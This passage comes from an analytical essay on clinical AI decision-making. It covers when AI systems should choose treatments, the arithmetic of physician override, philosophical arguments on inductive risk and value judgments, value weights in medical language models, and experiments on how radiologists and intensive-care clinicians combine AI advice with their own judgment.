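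A direct test would use systematic reviews, in which researchers find and combine all the studies on a question. Testers would give a model the studies from each review but not the review's conclusion, then compare the model's conclusion with the review's. The reviews would have to be published after the model's training, because otherwise the model might repeat a conclusion it had already seen. Many of them would also have to end in uncertainty, since a model that always favors one treatment could score well on the rest. A system that did badly on this test should not choose between treatments whose trials conflict, even if it is very good at diagnosis.

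The case for letting AI choose is strongest where an agreed target has already settled most of the value judgments, as with insulin dosing. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, which gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system adjusts the dose within them. Emma's choice of antidepressant has no such target. Rajiva Gupta, the physician who describes UpDoc in Hindustan Times, notes that automating a diagnosis does not settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted.

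### Whether a physician should be able to stop it

*Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a separate Khosla Ventures essay by Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, rejects the principle that doctors must always have the final say. They ask only for a willingness to experiment with models of care "that put AI in control". Emanuel's reasoning, as he explained it to Southwick, is that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a physician who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

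The arithmetic supports him at that level of accuracy. Let a be the share of the system's recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the physician stops, and f the share of right ones that the physician stops by mistake. Let L be the harm that stopping a wrong recommendation prevents, and K the harm that stopping a right one causes. The power to stop the system helps patients on average if

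(1 − a) × c × L > a × f × K

Suppose the physician catches half of the errors and wrongly stops 1% of the good recommendations.

| Accuracy of the AI system | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.8% (MIRA's diagnoses) | 122 | 61 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

At 99.9% accuracy, the physician does more harm than good unless following a wrong recommendation is more than about 20 times as harmful as stopping a good one. At MIRA's accuracy, the physician does much more good than harm. None of the diagnostic results behind the JAMA article comes close to 99.9%, so Emanuel's example describes a system he expects rather than one anyone has tested. The result also depends heavily on the physician. If the physician stopped more than about 7% of MIRA's good recommendations, and both mistakes were equally harmful, patients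 would be better off without the intervention.

Some errors are far more than 20 times as harmful as a delay. In March 2026, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose and labelling methamphetamine as safe, according to an emergency physician's essay in the Los Angeles Times, *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). A physician reading the prescription would probably have noticed, but a fixed limit on opioid doses would also have caught the tripled dose and would not be affected by fatigue. UpDoc relies partly on limits like this and can withhold its advice or tell a patient to seek help. Safeguards can therefore still stop the system when no physician is involved in individual decisions.

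The emergency physician, who has joined a company that offers AI care, also argues that many Americans cannot get or afford an appointment, so their alternative to AI is no care at all. The essay reports that only 1% of people with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs, and that the federal government is soliciting proposals for AI that would manage the disease independently. Even a system somewhat worse than a good cardiologist could greatly help a patient who would otherwise go untreated.

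Gupta warns India against this outcome, in which people who cannot afford a doctor get only AI. Both physicians may be right, because AI-only care can be better than nothing and still be worse than what richer patients get. It could also make governments less willing to pay for doctors. It would be easier to defend if patients could reach a physician when the system's answer was uncertain, and if somebody checked how the patients fared.

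US rules mostly assume that a physician is involved. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its oversight of software whose recommendations a physician can independently review, but not of software that works alone. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* points out that autonomous tools need a different approach to safety, because the usual one relies, at least in theory, on a human to check the output. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, ask whether it is time to license AI much as states license clinicians, and describe a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Utah has taken a smaller step with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot handles prescription renewals. A renewal continues a treatment that someone has already chosen, so most of the weighing of evidence is already done.

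## Whether weighing evidence can be separated from judging values

One compromise is to have the AI system estimate how likely each outcome is and let people decide how much each outcome matters. Patients would then benefit from the most accurate predictions available without taking on anyone else's priorities. This works only if the system can produce its estimates without anyone making value judgments along the way, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether science can avoid such judgments.

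### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that weighing evidence cannot be separated from judging values. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

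Rudner was unimpressed by the common, easier arguments for the same conclusion, that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their prejudices to work. His opponents could answer that the choice of problem comes before the research, and that prejudice is a lapse from good method. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers had tried to keep values out of the justification of theories even if values influenced discovery. Rudner argued that justification itself involves value judgments. Even the customary 5% significance level, at which about one in twenty tests of a useless treatment will seem to show an effect, reflects a choice about how much risk of error to tolerate.

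Wishes do not count as evidence in his argument. A physician's fear of missing a cancer is a reason to order a biopsy at a lower probability of disease, but it doesn't make cancer more likely.

Developers of clinical software that gives a yes-or-no answer make the kind of decision Rudner described. Suppose a program reads mammograms (breast X-rays), calculates the probability of cancer, and recommends a biopsy if it is above a cut-off the developer chose. Otherwise it recommends no further action. By setting the cut-off at 5%, the developer has in effect decided that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. A woman who thinks it is 49 times as bad would want a biopsy at anything above 2%. If her probability is 3%, the program recommends no further action, and she never learns that a biopsy would have suited her own values better.

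Philosophers who study medical AI have objected to built-in cut-offs for this reason. They propose that developers either show the probability or adjust the cut-off to each patient's attitude to the two errors, with a sensible default for patients who have no preference.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging values, and proposed that scientists in all fields report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. In his example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine tests free of active virus. That result might be enough evidence to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the decision will be wrong for one of the two groups, because a standard strict enough for the children is too strict for the monkeys. If the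 scientist reports a probability instead, the physician and the vet can each apply their own standard.

A reported 50% probability of disease is useful both to a patient who would want treatment at 40% or above and to one who would want it only at 60% or above, but a system that reports only "treat" gives the second patient the wrong advice.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 50% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 50%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that this was one of the most serious objections to his view, and that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

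The objection seems less damaging to clinical AI than to a general theory of science. A hospital can take the patients to whom a system gave a 50% chance of disease and check whether about half of them had it, without knowing how bad the disease is. Someone has to decide how many patients to check and how large a discrepancy to tolerate, and those decisions should depend on the stakes. But once the system has passed the check, patients can use the same probability even if they differ in how much risk they will accept.

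Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers must communicate their results. The same problem arises when clinical software can display only "low", "medium" or "high". Somebody must decide whether a 33% risk is low or medium, and one mistake may be much worse than the other.

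A value judgment can also get into the probability itself. Developers who worry that a model will overlook a rare disease sometimes count each sick patient several times during training. If each one counts w times and the true probability is p, a model trained on enough data will tend to report

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If developers make a missed case count three times as much as a false alarm (w = 3), a patient whose true chance of disease is 25% gets a reported chance of 50%. A physician who then applies the patient's own threshold counts the harm of a missed case twice. The physician can recover the true probability by dividing the reported odds by w, but only if they know w.

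### Choices that come before any probability

A harder problem for Jeffrey's division of labour is that people make choices before there is any probability to report. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces such choices through the equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The equation is far simpler than most AI, with only a few inputs, chiefly the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Physicians use the result to diagnose kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who is eligible for a transplant.

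The developers of the equation for estimating kidney function fitted it mostly to data from Black and White participants, so nobody knew how well it worked for many other groups. They judged it by how closely its estimates matched direct measurements. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for race, recorded only as Black or non-Black, because this improved the match. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force recommended a version fitted without race, to balance accuracy against equity.

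These choices don't all have to reflect someone's values, since researchers may simply recruit the participants they can reach. Once someone has chosen the target, how closely an equation matches it is a matter of fact. Rudner's opponents could therefore argue that the value judgments came before the science. But that argument is little help to a physician, who receives a number that already depends on those choices and can't reverse them at the bedside or supply data on people the developers never studied.

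### The AI Clinician's reward

The AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends treatment as well as making predictions. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers trained it on past patients' records, with a reward of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 100 points if not.

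Nothing else affected the score. Patients earned the same 100 points whether they went home well, needed dialysis for life, lost fingers because vasopressors restricted the fingers' blood supply, or died on day 91.

To see how a different reward could change the dose, suppose a higher dose of vasopressor gives a patient a 72% chance of survival and a lower dose gives 70%. (These figures are invented.) The expected rewards are 44 and 40 points, so the system recommends the higher dose. Suppose also that the higher dose causes a lasting injury in 12% of patients and the lower dose in 6%. If the designers had subtracted d points for each injury, the expected rewards would be

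higher dose: 44 − 0.12d
lower dose: 40 − 0.06d

The lower dose is better once d exceeds about 67, which is a third of the 200 points between survival and death. Two people who agree about every probability should therefore get different doses if one thinks a lasting injury is half as bad as death and the other thinks it is a quarter as bad.

Survival is a reasonable default goal for an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows. But even when someone does know them, nobody can make the AI Clinician account for injuries without retraining it, because it learned expected rewards rather than separate chances of survival, dialysis and injury. Designers could instead build a model that predicts each outcome separately and let the patient or family weigh the outcomes afterwards, much as Kleinerman and colleagues' sliders let physicians do for antidepressants. This is harder in sepsis, because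 physicians adjust the doses repeatedly and each decision affects the next.

### Values in medical language models

Language models rarely come with a list of numerical values for medical outcomes, so researchers change the instructions or the case and see how the recommendations change. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height. His growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per millilitre when tested, which is deficient under the US cut-off of 10 but normal under the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. When told to write as the boy's endocrinologist, the model produced a letter urging treatment. Its letter as his insurer refused treatment, and its letter as his parents advised the boy against it.

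Two of these results reveal little about the model's values, because the prompts told it to request approval when writing as the endocrinologist and to discourage the boy when writing as his parents. However, the letters also interpreted the same evidence differently. The boy's bones had matured to the level of a 15-year-old's. The endocrinologist's letter presented this as a reason to start treatment soon, before the chance to affect his growth had passed, while the insurer's letter presented it as a sign that he was growing normally. Changing the role therefore changed what the finding appeared to mean as well as how much his height mattered. A physician who asks such a system for the evidence alone could get a summary that already favours whoever wrote the system's instructions.

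Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, kept the role fixed and varied the cases. They told 12 models to answer as an experienced physician and gave them 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They put the same dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States. The researchers had labelled each option according to whether it promoted, violated or did not affect four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). They then estimated the weights that best explained each respondent's choices, using the formula

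log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here p is how often the respondent chose the first option, each Δ is the difference between the two options on one value, and each w is the weight on that value. The researchers converted the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four, which included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. Physicians also disagreed a great deal, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each model usually gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a case. A patient may well hear a different view from a second physician, but probably won't by asking the same model again.

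Chandak and colleagues also tested three models by rewriting the sentences that expressed the values in each case. Rewording these sentences without changing their meaning changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the question unchanged. Reversing their meaning changed it 23% of the time. The models therefore responded to the values and not only to the wording. Some of the advice that stayed the same after a reversal, about three quarters of cases, may have been right, since the medical facts can favour one option whatever the patient wants.

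The percentage shares are less reliable than they look. When eight physicians relabelled the options, they agreed only 59% of the time, mostly because they differed on whether an option affected a value at all. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians was much more stable. OpenAI funded part of the research, but the results are not favourable to its model.

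Another case shows why choices alone cannot fully reveal values. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia, who refused oral supplements. Asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians emphasised her autonomy and 53% the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also split. A clinician who expects forced feeding to fail might make the same choice as one who cares more about autonomy, and the method used by Chandak and colleagues would give both the same weights. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability separately, which handles this problem better if the models' decisions rest on the probabilities they report.

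Isaac Kohane of Harvard led the work on the feeding-tube case, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* He and his colleagues want clinical AI products to carry labels that disclose tendencies such as favouring aggressive treatment or saving money. Kohane is also an author of the GPT-4 demonstration and the study of 50 dilemmas, so the three sources are not independent.

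Basu varied the patient's stated preferences instead. Statements about risk tolerance shifted the advice most, by 31% of the largest possible shift, and statements about autonomy shifted it least, by 9%. The small effect of autonomy may be appropriate, because wanting to make one's own decisions is not a reason for stronger or weaker treatment. When a preference clearly favored one or the other, the four models shifted their advice in the right direction 62.5% to 100% of the time.

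Basu then tried to improve GPT-5.2's responses to one heart patient. Making it list the patient's values before answering did not help. Making it score each treatment against those values raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Labels might also have to differ by specialty. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2's advice was one point more aggressive on the five-point scale for the heart patient than for the cancer patient. But there was only one patient of each kind, so the difference may reflect the cases more than the specialties.

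### Whether a trial applies to this patient

Whether a trial's results hold for a frail 88-year-old whom it would have excluded is a question of fact. Her values don't affect how likely she is to bleed. *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine* points out that how well an AI system's answer fits a patient depends on the quality of its data and on how closely the patient resembles the people in it. In principle, whoever can estimate the effect of frailty most accurately should decide how much weight the trial gets.

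In practice, facts and values are easy to confuse. For every 100 patients with the disease, the drug in the earlier example prevented 5 strokes and caused 2 serious bleeds, which gave a threshold of 40% for a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If frail patients bleed twice as often, the net harm H rises from 2 to 4, the net benefit B falls from 3 to 1, and the threshold becomes 80%. A robust patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke also has a threshold of 80%. The formula multiplies the bleeding rate by the value weight, so the threshold doesn't show which of them is higher.

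The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If a study found that frail patients bleed no more than others, the frail patient's threshold should return to 40%, but the robust patient's should stay where it is. A physician who had allowed for frailty by increasing the weight on bleeding might not realise that the weight should now be reduced.

The physician may also know something that the record leaves out. The patient might have fallen twice last month, or her husband, who used to organise her pills, might have died. Like Meehl's broken leg, such a fact can outweigh everything in the system's calculation. If the system accepts new information, the physician can enter the fact and get a new estimate. Otherwise the physician has to guess how much the fact matters, and could easily overestimate its importance.

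When nobody has studied frail patients, weighing the evidence again involves value judgments. One hospital might assume that the trial applies to them until someone shows otherwise, which risks extra bleeds. Another might assume that it does not apply, which risks preventable strokes. A physician who thinks that bleeding rates of 2% and 4% are equally likely can use the average, 3%, which gives a threshold of 60%. This is more sensible than either blanket rule, but "equally likely" is still a guess. Because of that guess, a patient with a 50% chance of the disease would not get the drug, although treatment would have been favoured using the trial's own figures.

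### Which weights can be handed over

An AI system can take over the evidential weights that a hospital can check against outcomes. If its predicted bleeding rates prove accurate for patients like the one being treated, the physician has no good reason to substitute less accurate ones. Jeffrey's reply is adequate in such cases if the developers report the probability itself, correct for any extra weight they gave to missed cases, and say which patients their data left out.

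Outcome data cannot settle value weights in this way. Software can still help because, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine* observes, it offers a chance to state the values that clinicians often leave unspoken. The AI Clinician's reward is easier to inspect than most physicians' priorities, even though it is the same for every patient. Before training a system, people also have to choose which outcomes it will predict. At that stage, patients who have had the disease could point out harms that the designers would not think to include.

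People still dispute how much evidence is enough to rely on an estimate. Rudner was right that it depends on the stakes, but the developer knows best how limited the data are, and the patient bears the consequences. Reporting a range would leave more of the judgment to the patient. If a system gives the probability of disease as 33% to 50%, a patient who wants treatment only above 60% can decline it wherever in that range the true probability lies, while one whose threshold is 40% still has to decide. Someone also has to choose how wide the range should be, and that depends on how bad it would be if the true probability lay outside it.

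## Whether decisions improve when physicians reweigh what the AI says

Even an accurate AI system makes mistakes. A physician who has examined the patient may correct some of them, or may spoil a good prediction. Experiments can show which happens more often, but their results are easier to judge with a standard for good reweighing.

### What good reweighing would be

Suppose a physician and an AI system each estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let σh be the physician's typical error (its standard deviation) and σa the system's. If the two make their errors independently, the most accurate average of the two estimates gives the AI's estimate a weight of

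σh² / (σh² + σa²)

and gives the physician's estimate the rest. If the physician is typically off by 10 percentage points and the system by 5, the AI's weight is 100/125, or 0.8. The combined estimate is typically off by about 4.5 points, so a physician who is only half as accurate as the system can still improve on it.

The physician adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the AI's ideal weight becomes

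(σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

For the same physician and system, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Ideal weight on the physician | Typical error of the ideal combination | Largest weight on the physician that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.5 points | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.8 points | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 points | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the physician does best to leave the system's estimate unchanged. The last column shows how easily a physician can make the estimate worse. Giving each estimate a weight of 0.5 produces a typical error of 5.6 points even when the errors are independent, compared with 5 for the system alone.

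A physician therefore helps mainly by knowing something the software doesn't. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy, although the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs. A physician who has asked about the patient's home can correct the recommendation, but one who has read only the record the software used probably can't.

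### Radiologists and an X-ray classifier

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine an AI system's estimates with their own. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each patient, the radiologist estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither. The AI system was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

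Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the system's lacked.

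Seeing the AI's probabilities still did not make the physicians more accurate on average, although it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

On average, gains in some cases roughly cancelled losses in others. Seeing the AI's output made radiologists more accurate when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information cannot make someone who uses it correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's estimates with their own badly.

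To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable exponents:

final odds = (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. If a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20% and then sees an AI output with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability should rise to 71%, provided the AI's evidence is entirely new. With the fitted exponents, it rises to only 35%.

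The radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can explain why the output made some readings worse, whereas underweighting good evidence only wastes some of it. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist who sees a worrying shadow estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like further evidence of disease, and the fitted formula raises the radiologist's estimate to 67%. But if the AI's 30% already takes account of the same shadow, it is probably a reason to lower the estimate.

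Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating a radiologist's reading and the AI's as independent leads the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's output increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas using it correctly would have reduced the error by 0.085.

Teaching radiologists to trust the AI more is not enough, because in the example a radiologist who gave its output full weight but still ignored the overlap would go from 60% to 85%. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, makes the general point that too little trust can partly compensate for counting shared evidence twice. A more capable AI can even make decisions less accurate when people count that evidence twice. Training should therefore cover the overlap as well as the system's accuracy, though nobody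 has shown that physicians can learn to allow for the overlap.

The same habits appear outside radiology. Bennouna analysed ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, and found that they gave the AI's information about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Assistance still raised their accuracy by 21 points, so people can use AI badly and still do much better than they would without it. In another experiment, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI gave a verbal recommendation instead of a probability, and participants again held on to their first judgment too firmly.

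The radiology experiment treated specialists' opinion as the correct answer, and that opinion could be wrong, though the results held up under several other definitions. The radiologists were reading old cases, but they did about as well as the hospital radiologists who first read them. Still, 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with the AI's help, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a replication by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more, which makes sense because choosing the right weight requires some idea of σh.

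### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their own reading with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to divide cases of airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) between the AI alone, the radiologist alone, and the radiologist with the AI's output. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than about $100, the cheapest division has the AI handle nearly all cases. If a missed case costs much more, radiologists take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

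In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose a similar division, in which a hospital would consider not just the AI's confidence but also how much harm a mistake could do, the patient's history, and which mistakes the AI and clinicians tend to make. For example, one prostate cancer tool is known to perform poorly on certain unusual forms of the disease, so a pathologist should read those biopsies. In one version they cite, AI reported the scans it was confident were normal and radiologists read the others. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for radiologists working without AI.

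The two proposals differ on the most serious cases. Jia and colleagues want clinician and AI to decide those together, but in Agarwal's experiment the gains disappeared when radiologists and AI worked together. Jia and colleagues would also show the clinician the AI's reasons, which the radiologists did not see. Those reasons could plausibly help the clinician notice that both had relied on the same shadow, but the results so far support having them decide separately. Jia and colleagues think their scheme suits radiology and pathology better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change by the hour.

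### The wider evidence and newer models

Emanuel's claim that physicians make AI perform worse is based on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that these combinations often fell short on decision tasks but showed more promise on creative ones.

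Outperforming "the better of the two" is a demanding standard. If a physician scores 70% alone, the AI 85%, and the two together 80%, the result counts as a loss in the meta-analysis even though the physician has improved by 10 points. Janhonen and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of more than 100 controlled trials, in which computerised decision support improved both care and patients' outcomes. The two findings are compatible if most of those trials compared clinicians who had the software with those who did not. That comparison should matter more to a hospital that will keep its physicians anyway, while a hospital considering AI alone needs the comparison Vaccaro and colleagues made.

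In real clinics, often only part of the benefit reaches patients, as in the Kenyan trial of AI-supported diagnosis. Hospitals have used sepsis-warning software for years with only modest improvements, largely because clinicians do not consistently change what they do after a warning.

Much of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023. One round of the radiology experiment took place in the first half of 2022, according to the registry entry *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), and the classifier dates from 2019. According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did best on tasks that people do better than AI. Newer models probably now do many of those tasks better than people. The finding that clinical history gives the radiologist an advantage is also at least partly out of date, because a model that reads notes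 as well as images has much of that history too. Better models make smaller errors, and models that read what the physician reads will probably share more of the physician's errors. Both changes reduce the ideal weight on the physician's judgment.

A better model does not correct the way people combine evidence, though. GPT-4o is far more capable than an X-ray classifier, and in Bennouna's analysis it was already accurate enough that leaving the decision to it would have been best. Trusting it the right amount would have gained its users only another 2.6 points. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results apply to generative AI. A physician can ask a language model which findings it relied on. The answer might expose the overlap, or it might be persuasive but have little to do with how the model reached its estimate.

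### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists who give AI too little weight on average can still make particular mistakes by following it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should have led them to reject it. To measure this bias, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong, and they often plant wrong advice to get enough of them.

Janhonen and colleagues describe a randomised crossover study from 2023, in which clinicians read cases with and without AI. The AI made them more accurate overall, but nearly half of their errors with AI were associated with misleading advice. If a clinician makes 20 errors in 100 cases alone and 12 with AI, the AI has helped, even if it caused 6 of the 12. Clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to misleading advice. In interviews, they were all optimistic about their performance with AI and denied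 that it had misled them, so asking physicians whether they rely too much on a system is unlikely to reveal much.

A second study found that correct automated diagnoses helped people reading electrocardiograms, while incorrect ones made them significantly less accurate. The researchers suggested listing several possible diagnoses, because the reader would then have to choose among them and the right one would more likely be on the list. The 2023 team instead recommended suppressing the AI's output and reported that this reduced errors.

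Studies that plant mistakes in the AI's advice reveal little about its overall benefit unless the system's real error rate is known. Suppose correct advice raises physicians' accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The system then helps overall as long as fewer than a quarter of its recommendations are wrong. A trial that makes half of them wrong would show a 10-point loss, while a hospital whose system is wrong 5% of the time would still gain 8 points. But each mistake may do more harm in practice, because physicians who have seen 19 correct answers in a row are likely to check the twentieth less carefully.

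### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating in intensive care

Treatment recommendations are harder to study than diagnoses because the right answer is often unknown. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis system whose reward counted only survival. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one hospital system to think aloud while treating four patients from old records. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI and the other three with the system's recommendations and different amounts of explanation. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

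Clinicians made the same choice as the system, on both fluids and vasopressors, in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. That is roughly 30 of 72 decisions against 8 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made clinicians rate the system as more useful but did not make them follow it more often. The transcripts showed four patterns:

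| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Decisions the AI did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored every recommendation | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiated, accepting some parts | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Considered, accepting all or nothing | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Trusted at least part of every recommendation | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Half of the clinicians negotiated. One followed the advice to start a vasopressor but added fluids. Another gave fluids first and planned to start the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. This may be good practice, but the AI Clinician's estimate of the value of each pair of doses assumes that later doses will follow its recommendations. If a clinician follows only part of its advice now and ignores it at the next decision, the system has not evaluated the resulting treatment.

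The recommendations also seem to have led some clinicians to disagree with their colleagues without fully following the AI. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched the choice most of the senior physicians had made. With AI, 50% did, and only 6 of the 36 decisions that differed from the majority choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. The drop from 63% to 50% was not statistically significant, and it is unknown whether those patients would have done better.

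Clinicians had some good reasons to discount the advice. Eleven said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responds. The system had no such information, so a physician who gathered it might improve on the advice. The doses it suggested could also look odd. One clinician compared 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

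Other reasons were weaker. Eight clinicians expected the system to repeat the treatment guidelines, and five, mostly experienced, judged it by whether it agreed with their own practice. A system that met those standards would give them no new information.

### Giving physicians something to reason with

Clinicians often reject a finished recommendation, so some designers offer smaller pieces of information instead. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) call these reasoning cues in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They observed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then gave 25 physicians in specialist training four difficult sepsis cases, three with AI and one without. A model found the 100 most similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of cue, such as the patient's unusual features, the risk of death, how often other clinicians had chosen a plan, and a recommended plan.

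Mentioning a treatment could prompt physicians to consider it. For one man with fluid building up late in his hospital stay, 12 of the 19 physicians who saw a cue mentioning diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and 9 of those 12 did. Only 1 of the 6 physicians without AI considered them. The numbers are small (p is about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test), but the effect is plausible. It also doesn't require physicians to trust the system's judgement, since they still have to decide whether the drug makes sense.

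Physicians went back to the evidence when the system flagged unusual features of a patient. It flagged one woman's history of heart valve disease, which might be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan had shown no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue looked for more evidence, decided that the valve problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. Because the cue seemed to suggest limiting fluids but led physicians to the opposite conclusion, a count of how often they follow the system would have missed its influence. Features that the patient shared with similar patients had no visible effect on any of the physicians.

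Cues about other clinicians' choices are more worrying. One physician wanted to stop intravenous fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another plan. If those clinicians had the same training and habits as this physician, they probably made the same errors, so their choices deserve little extra weight. The popularity of a treatment also doesn't show that it worked.

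Differences in predicted risk can also mislead. For one patient, the system showed the best outcomes among similar patients whose clinicians had stopped both fluids and vasopressors, but those patients may well have come off treatment because they were already recovering. The physician who saw this cue was surprised, thought of a sedative that might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, and gave some fluid anyway. Another physician accepted a similar comparison and chose diuretics because the outcomes looked better. The first response is safer because the outcomes in past records depend on which patients received a drug as well as on what the drug did.

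Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the plans in this second experiment were better. The cues changed how physicians reasoned, sometimes for the better as far as an outsider can judge. Physicians wanted the cues mainly for complex cases, and for routine cases they preferred confirmation that they were following the guidelines.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's output

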